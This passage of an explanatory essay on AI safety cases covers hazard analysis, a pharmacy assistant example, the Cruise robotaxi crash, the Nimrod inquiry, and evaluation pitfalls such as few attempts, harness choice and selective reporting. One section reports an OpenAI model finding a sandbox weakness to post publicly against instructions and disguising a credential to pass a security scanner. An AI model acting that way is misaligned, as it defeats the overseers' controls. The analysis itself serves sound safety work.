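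Doshi and colleagues start from what each person values, such as privacy, and identify a loss that would violate it, such as a leak of private information. They derive a requirement from the loss, then turn the requirement into a rule that software outside the AI model can enforce: no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. In a formal model of the assistant, an automated search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee covers only the design they modelled, and it depends on every piece of data having the right privacy label. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working assistant.

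Developers of frontier models do not seem to work this way, at least in what they publish. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. His evidence that STPA does better is weaker. He applied it to one published scenario, which shows that it can find causes of harm but not how many of them a good workshop would have missed. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's systems. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, though the incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services.

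### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, is a car industry standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It covers functional insufficiencies, such as a sensor that works as designed but does not detect enough for the task. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them.

For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, someone crossing in daylight is a known safe scenario if the engineers have tested it and the car stops. Low sun that blinds the camera is a known unsafe scenario, which the engineers could deal with by adding radar or limiting when the function operates. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror might be an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody thinks of it or a car encounters one. There are also many unknown safe scenarios, which nobody has considered but which would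 cause no harm.

The aim is to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. A fixed benchmark can help with the known scenarios, because people can write test items for them. Finding the unknown ones requires a search, for example through hazard analysis, varied simulation or supervised driving. A benchmark result with no failures gives little indication of how many unsafe scenarios remain undiscovered.

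### Eight hazards at the pharmacy

The table lists eight hazards that the pharmacy might find with these methods. Suppose the testers sent the 520 prompts as chat messages, with no ordering system or customer records connected.

| Hazard | Do the 520 prompts touch it? | Possible control | Evidence the committee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives wrong advice about a dose or interaction | Yes, for adversarial wordings | A pharmacist answers questions about high-risk medicines | Pharmacists' marks on replies to a sample of real questions |
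| It fails to refer an emergency | Slightly, if the scoring rule counts missing referrals | Separate software that looks for signs of an emergency and shows urgent instructions | Missed referrals among emergencies described in customers' own words |
| It changes an order for the wrong patient | No | A second identity check before any change | Trials with shared email addresses and similar names |
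| It changes a dose without clinical approval | No | The ordering software blocks the change until a pharmacist approves it | A review of the block and attempts to get around it |
| It obeys an instruction hidden in an email | No | The customer confirms every change while logged in | Attacks planted in emails and attachments |
| It discloses another customer's data | No | Access only to the logged-in customer's records | Tests of the access rules and an audit of the logs |
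| A repeat medicine stops arriving | No | An alert to staff when an order lapses | Simulated orders that run for several months |
| A pharmacist never sees an urgent question the assistant passed on | No | A time limit, after which the question goes to someone else | A trial of the queue at the expected volume |

The prompts cover the first hazard, perhaps the second, and none of the other six. More prompts would not change that unless the pharmacy also changed what it tested and what it connected to the assistant.

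The committee can assess several rows without benchmarking the model. For the block on dose changes, it needs to know that the block works and that pharmacists read what they approve. The last row depends mainly on staffing, because an assistant that correctly forwards every urgent question could still send questions faster than two pharmacists can answer them.

The controls can also create hazards. A strict identity check could stop a carer from cancelling a dangerous order for a confused parent. The committee should therefore repeat the analysis after choosing the controls, and again if the pharmacy gives the assistant a new tool.

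### Dangerous weapons and deceptive models

Feakins and colleagues sketch a hazard analysis for a frontier model. The top claim in their diagram is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it by considering two hazards. The first is that the model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while people are watching because that serves some other goal. For each hazard, they describe controls during development, at deployment and after release, with evidence for each stage.

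A model can acquire knowledge about weapons from its training data, which are too vast for developers to remove all the relevant material. Developers can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect. They can then add deliberative alignment, further training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter users, and the risk owner has to decide whether that side effect is acceptable.

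In this argument, a benchmark of harmful requests would be evidence about refusals, but not about what was in the training data or what happens after release. The case study is only an illustration. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it does not show that any actual model is safe. The two hazards are examples from a longer list that nobody has agreed on.

Feakins and colleagues also use terms more loosely than their own definitions allow. They call weapons capability a hazardous event, but it looks more like a hazard, a potential source of harm. The event would be a person using the model's help to make a weapon. The distinction affects which controls an analyst looks for, because a developer can limit the capability, who has access to it, or what an attacker can do with an answer.

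Severity is even harder to rate. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying severity by probability then gives infinity for every such hazard, however unlikely. They suggest that the problem is eased by ALARP, which requires reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That seems doubtful, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. An approver would still have to set a finite severity or rule out some outcomes without weighing them.

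Safety cases that consider only catastrophes also miss smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes hazardous only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. Habli and colleagues address this gap with a wider argument called BIG, which is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded.

The top level of the BIG argument is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk, and whether people keep enough control over their own decisions. The level below covers the whole system, including its operators and surroundings. The lowest level covers the AI models, with separate arguments for models built for one purpose and general-purpose models. A benchmark result usually belongs at this lowest level, and someone has to trace it up to a hazard before it can support a claim about safety in use.

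The middle level covers hazards that no test of the model alone could find. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that always required the prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. An analyst would have to know how the ward works in practice to see this hazard.

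The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues, is a set of templates illustrated with systems from satellites to dressing robots. Its system argument covers what happens both within and outside the intended context. Habli and colleagues also call for a separate argument that the analysts have found all the hazardous scenarios, including how the analysts generated, reviewed and updated the list. This is sensible, though explaining the method cannot prove that the list is complete. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to try safety cases on actual AI systems in many fields.

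### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when the lights changed, while a woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of its way in time, so it kept accelerating. She left its lane but stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them.

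The impact sent her into the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The car dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before her body made a wheel spin and the software stopped the car. Otherwise it might have gone up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. The woman survived with severe injuries.

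The technical report found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. Pulling over clears the road and is probably right after a minor scrape, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. The car could have pulled over smoothly in every test without any of the tests covering this hazard.

According to the reports, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman replies that a pedestrian being thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. Even without predicting where the pedestrian would land, a developer could have made the car slow down near an imminent collision, or wait for a person's approval before moving again. Koopman does not know whether Cruise had listed and accepted the hazard or had never listed it.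 He also advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

After the crash, Cruise kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive pointed to their overall safety record and the rarity of the event. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such collision. Analysts can ask when pulling over would be dangerous without driving any miles. The answer is easier to see after an accident, but STPA requires analysts to ask that question about every action the car can take.

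Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. The update dealt only with what happens after a collision. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had also identified two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably a response more to Cruise's handling of the crash than to the crash itself. The company had not drawn the department's attention to the dragging, and its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted it. A regulator that relies on an operator to report newly discovered hazards can be badly misled by such an omission.

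### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes hazards that appeared when a model became more persistent. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When a limited group inside OpenAI then used the model under monitoring, the model did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

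In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

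In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been told to solve. When a security scanner blocked an access credential, the model disguised the credential to get it through. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was circumventing the scanner. OpenAI concluded that safeguards that check one action at a time can allow every step of a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole.

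The sandbox presumably had the same weakness when earlier models used it, but they did not persist long enough to find it. A hazard list made for one model may therefore be incomplete for its successor, even if the tools and permissions stay the same.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, gave users a better view of what it was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

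This is useful evidence that monitored use can reveal hazards that earlier tests missed. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI did not give the number of situations or the share of misbehaviour caught, and it noted that the model might not repeat the same actions in a recreation. One incident that OpenAI rated as low severity involved a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, which timed out before it ran. If OpenAI based the rating on that outcome, a hazard analyst would probably rate the incident as more severe, because the command might run next time.

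Tests built from incidents make known hazards harder to overlook. OpenAI says that better performance on them also led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. But these tests are based on past events, and a developer who trains too closely on them could fix the recorded cases and miss similar ones. OpenAI writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

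### When nobody can list every hazard

Developers cannot list every hazard of a general-purpose model, because millions of people can use it for purposes its developer has never considered. They can still limit how much harm an unlisted hazard could do and improve their chances of finding it early, so hazard analysis is useful for these models as well as for reactors and pharmacies.

Restricting the context reduces the number of hazards. Doshi and colleagues chose an assistant with one job because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Restricting permissions helps prevent harm even from causes nobody has thought of. If the pharmacy's assistant cannot issue refunds, no sequence of messages can make it issue one, provided that software the model cannot change enforces the restriction. Restrictions on topics are less reliable, since customers will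 ask about other things and the underlying model can usually answer.

A staged release limits how many people an unknown hazard can reach. Suppose the hazard occurs in a share q of conversations, and staff notice a share d of the occurrences. In n conversations, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − (1 − dq)^n.

A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will occur about ten times in a first stage of 10,000, so staff who notice every occurrence are almost certain to discover it. If the hazard occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of discovering it is only 9.5 per cent, or 4.9 per cent if staff notice half the occurrences. A first stage in which staff notice no hazards is therefore good evidence about common hazards but weak evidence about rare ones.

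Monitoring increases d, the share that staff notice, and it may also let them stop a harm that has begun, if they recognise it and act in time. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds but were too late. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public submission, but other contestants had already seen it and went on to use the method. Some harms leave no trace in the conversation, as when a customer follows bad advice and never writes again. To find those, the pharmacy would have to telephone a sample of customers or check later prescriptions.

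The committee can also estimate how many hazards are missing from its list. Suppose pharmacists and software engineers work separately. The pharmacists list 20 hazards, the engineers list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The engineers found half of the pharmacists' hazards. If they also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both groups probably miss obscure hazards, so the true number is likely to be higher.

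Whatever the estimate, the committee can reserve part of the risk it accepts for unlisted hazards. If it will tolerate ten harmful events a month, it might require that listed hazards account for no more than six, leaving four for the rest. It will have no data to show whether four is enough, but writing the number down lets others challenge it. If unlisted hazards cause four events in the first month, the committee has a clear reason to stop and repeat the analysis.

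None of these measures works well when even one occurrence of the harm would be unacceptable. At the pharmacy, the assistant could begin by drafting order changes for a pharmacist to send, so that a person would have a chance to catch a mistake nobody had foreseen. A developer whose model might help someone make a weapon has fewer options, because a single answer may be enough and can't be taken back.

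## Why one good demonstration is not enough

Before the vote, the pharmacy's engineers show the release committee a live conversation. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen and mentions that she is on warfarin, a blood thinner. The assistant warns her about bleeding and refers her to a pharmacist. The committee now knows that the assistant can recognise this interaction, but not how often it will do so or what it will say to a customer who forgets to mention the warfarin.

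### What one run can prove

"The assistant can recognise the interaction" means that it does so in at least one conversation, so one example proves it. "The assistant does not give dangerous advice" covers every conversation in the operating context, or nearly every one if the committee tolerates a few failures. One good conversation is consistent with that claim, but also with one reply in five being dangerous. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, a single clean trial puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 95 per cent.

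One bad conversation or failed test prompt refutes the claim that an assistant never gives dangerous advice, but one good reply does not show that the assistant is safe. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the model's success is the result that refutes a safety claim. If a model breaks into a test network once, the argument that it is unable to do so is false, but a single failed attempt does not show that the argument is true.

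### How often one attempt misleads

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the attack, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

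If a model's true success rate at an attack is 30 per cent, a tester who makes one attempt will see a failure 70 per cent of the time. Three attempts will all fail 0.7³, or 34 per cent, of the time. In either case, the tester could accurately report that the model did not complete the attack, and a reader could easily conclude that it cannot. The table shows how often a tester would see no successes if the attempts are independent.

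| True success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If the true success rate is 30 per cent, a tester who makes nine attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no success. But the tester doesn't know the rate in advance, and ten attempts measure it only roughly. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate were 7 per cent, another tester making ten attempts would have about an even chance of seeing no success.

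How much a given rate matters depends on who can try again. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance per attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, provided that failed attempts take little effort and alert nobody. At the pharmacy, each customer acts on the answer she gets. An assistant that handles the warfarin question properly 99 per cent of the time will almost always look good in a demonstration, but if 100 customers ask, there is only a 37 per cent chance that they all get a good answer.

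Testers also learn less from repeated attempts when they all fail at the same place. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise. Testers would have learned little about how it would handle the rest of the exercise from more attempts that stopped there.

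By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. But a developer who had written in April that the model could not complete Cooling Tower would have had to withdraw that claim for the new version in May.

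The successes show that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access. But neither network had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks.

### The same model in another set-up

AISI's attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Another model, GPT-5.5, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

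The software around the model, called a harness, can matter even more than the budget. It passes information to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports one model's best scores under two harnesses. The best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It was 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

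ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness. With the standard harness and reasoning set to "low", it scored 17.5 per cent. A developer could cite that score, a genuine result from a properly run test, as evidence of inability, even though the model almost completed the benchmark under other conditions.

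OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model did unexpectedly badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a harness that suited its model, but it also used these settings in its own products.

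Which of Astra's scores is relevant depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An inability argument requires testing with the strongest set-up that a capable attacker could build. For the pharmacy's assistant, the relevant set-up is the one customers will use, including the ordering system that was missing when testers sent the 520 prompts.

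The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-team results can also depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. A statement that "red-teaming found no serious problems" is hard to assess without these details.

### Which results reach the approver

When results vary this much, whoever chooses which ones to report can change the conclusion without misstating any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opened with the 99.9 per cent score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this score was then compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the difference. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent,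 which was still far ahead of Sol, but a reader of the first comparison would have overestimated the improvement.

Selection can also undermine a clean result. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers write ten versions of the assistant's instructions, all of them unsafe, with a harm rate of 1 in 200. Any one version has only a 7 per cent chance of passing 520 prompts. If the engineers test each version on a fresh set of prompts and submit one that passes, the chance that they will have something to submit is

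1 − (1 − 0.07)^10,

or about 54 per cent using the unrounded figure. The committee sees one version with a clean result and may not know that the other nine existed.

Repeated tries greatly weaken the evidence. A version with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time, so a clean result from a single planned test would cut the odds that the assistant is the unsafe kind by a factor of almost 13. A clean result after ten tries would cut those odds by slightly less than half, because at least one of the ten versions was fairly likely to pass even if all were unsafe. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would restore the original strength of the evidence, provided the engineers report the result whatever it is.

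Engineers can end up favoring good results without being dishonest. They are more likely to look for a mistake in the test after a bad result than after a good one, and when they find one, they run the test again. The pharmacy can limit this bias by deciding in advance which version, prompts and settings will count, and by logging every run, including abandoned ones.

Companies also choose whether to test a model before or after adding its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported both sets of results. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, and Anthropic's results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models covered only a "low-refusal" version.

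In one small experiment, researchers tested four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and then on 39 dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but o1 complied with 10 to 15 per cent of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45 per cent on the questions. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous, and one who saw only the refusals would have thought the same of o1 and Gemini.

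The models are old now, the sample of 39 requests is small, and Bowen and colleagues had to estimate capability from the released versions. But an approver needs both measurements, because the refusals indicate how well the safeguards work and the knowledge scores indicate how much harm could follow if someone gets past them.

### A trial that found no clear effect

An honestly reported study can still mislead a reader who wants reassurance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks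 that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). These figures alone do not show that the models gave no help.

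The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. The actual rate was much lower, and they calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The internet group had five completions, so the other group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant by the trial's own test. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

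Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with access to language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. The difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among those who attended nearly every session. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

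The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for these beginners with these models. If the pooled estimate is sound, the models probably didn't make success on a typical task more than 2.6 times as likely. The trial doesn't rule out a doubling, or no effect. It also doesn't cover people with more training, or tools built for laboratory work. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say the trial's results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

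Hong and colleagues chose models for their trial that had scored well on biology tests, but those scores did not translate into a large advantage in the lab. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner might not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A developer could reasonably cite the trial as a reason not to infer great danger from a high benchmark score, but not as proof that there is no danger.

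### The Nimrod safety case

People who already believe a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their belief and to accept it more readily. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The best-known example in safety cases is the Nimrod, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers. An extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books) adds that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

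Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risks and prevented the accident. The inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, lists a hot-air duct and a modification for in-flight refuelling as sources of a catastrophic fire risk. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss, and that earlier incidents should have been a warning.

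The Nimrod Review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real but weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire. If a fault destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, the fleet still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through any particular 30 years without a loss. Because people already assumed the Nimrod was safe, they treated writing the safety case as paperwork. An approver would have seen that it had taken several years and involved an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser.

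The inquiry's verdict applies more to this safety case than to safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave thought a proper safety case would have prevented the accident, which implies that the method could have worked. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reminder that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

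### Whether safety cases invite the mistake

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, thinks the safety-case method itself is flawed. Her MIT working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which other researchers date to 2011, compares safety cases with other ways of certifying dangerous systems. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she objected that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that a reviewer who follows the argument is prone to the same bias. She added that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every new argument on its merits. She considers prescriptive rules based on past experience more effective.

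She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". A higher accident rate in offshore oil is weak evidence against safety cases, because oil platforms would be dangerous under any form of regulation. A fair test would compare similar platforms under different rules.

The objection that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias is harder to dismiss. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further than Leveson's summary and writes that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defended safety cases in 2020 but accepted that this risk was credible. They rejected some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of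 development.

In the same 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a serious problem. Perhaps they follow prescribed objectives that leave less room to choose favourable evidence. This would support Leveson's position where good rules exist. But there is little past experience to base such rules on for frontier AI, and a developer that only had to pass a prescribed benchmark could choose its runs just as selectively.

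Ryan Greenblatt, who led the research on password-locked models, has a similar worry about AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects", meaning it would make researchers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. A researcher who has to produce a case for safety has a reason to stop investigating once the case looks convincing. Having to report the risks instead gives them less reason to prefer one result to another, though an employer that wants to release the model can put pressure on them in either role.

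Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluators may stop too early if they confirm only "a single compelling safety case". If "testing can stop" at that point, a developer needs to show only either that the unprotected model lacks dangerous abilities or that the protected one reliably refuses. Evaluations should also help people plan, they argue. For example, testing the refusals of a harmless model indicates whether the same safeguards might hold in a more dangerous successor.

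Feakins and colleagues object that this view effectively makes a straw man of safety cases. That is a little unfair, since Bowen and colleagues present it as an alternative to their own position. But Bowen and colleagues answer the view without questioning its premise, and Feakins and colleagues are right that the premise is wrong. In British military practice, engineers keep assessing a system until it leaves service. Safety engineers dismissively call a safety case that nobody looks at after approval "shelf-ware". Cooling Tower shows why upkeep matters for AI too, since a later version of the same model could do what the earlier one could not.

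Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a good safety case consists largely of the evidence he wants, collected throughout development. This deals with the complaint that writing arguments takes the place of investigation. But whoever writes the safety case still has a motive to find the evidence persuasive, so someone else has to look for what the writer missed.

Independent challenge is the usual remedy. Another contributor to the 2014 thread included among the points at issue the possibility that an explicit argument increases the need for strong adversarial review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who build a model's safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. It also recommends giving the team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more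 effort. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, however, so formal independence is not enough. The challengers also need time, access to the system and the authority to delay approval.

Reviewers should also be explicitly required to search for evidence against the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues suggest that they consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't show that asking someone to argue the other side is a bad idea. At the pharmacy, one pharmacist could spend a week trying to show that the assistant should not be released, and the committee could read her report first. Reviewers can then record each specific objection as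 a defeater and check whether the developer has answered it.

### Would the document look the same if the system were unsafe?

An approver can ask whether each piece of evidence in a safety case would be about as likely to appear if the system were unsafe. If so, the evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly affect the decision, however impressive it looks. The pharmacy's live conversation is weak evidence because an assistant that gave dangerous advice to one customer in fifty would nearly always have performed just as well. A statement that the team followed best practice is also weak evidence, unless following it would have exposed the faults that matter.

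When developers use test results to guide training, they may correct whatever fails and release the first version that passes. That version will pass whether training removed the fault, fitted the model to those tests or made it better at recognising them. Held-out tests help distinguish these possibilities. Results from earlier versions may also help, because a model that learned to hide a fault probably showed it before then.

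The committee has to ask about one kind of fault at a time. A red team that had found the faulty copy the engineer planted would probably also have reported a similar fault in the real assistant. But its report would probably have been the same if the ordering software was sending medicines to old addresses.

Before the results come in, the committee can ask the engineers to write down which results would lead them to recommend against release, then compare that list with what they later submit. An engineer might write that two missed interactions among 500 real customer emails would be too many. If the test then finds three, the engineers may have good reasons to change the limit, but they will have to explain them to a committee that has seen the original limit.

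## How evidence is combined and judged sufficient

By now the pharmacy's committee might have a passing benchmark result, a hazard log, a red-team report and a pharmacist's promise to monitor the assistant. Whether this is enough depends on the claim the evidence has to support and how much harm would follow if that claim were false. Twenty marked replies might be enough to let an assistant recommend moisturisers, while 20,000 might be too few to let it set insulin doses unsupervised.

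### Risk and confidence

Suppose a committee is 95 per cent sure that at most one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The one in 10,000 is a limit on the risk, and the 95 per cent is the committee's confidence in that limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats these as two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the committee knew the harm rate exactly, it could not predict which customer would get a harmful reply. More evidence can reduce only its uncertainty about the rate.

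The distinction mattered when British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware backup for which engineers could claim greater reliability. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and representative testing after licensing supported it with high confidence. But according to Bishop and colleagues, it was unclear how confident the regulators had needed to be or what they should have done about the remaining doubt.

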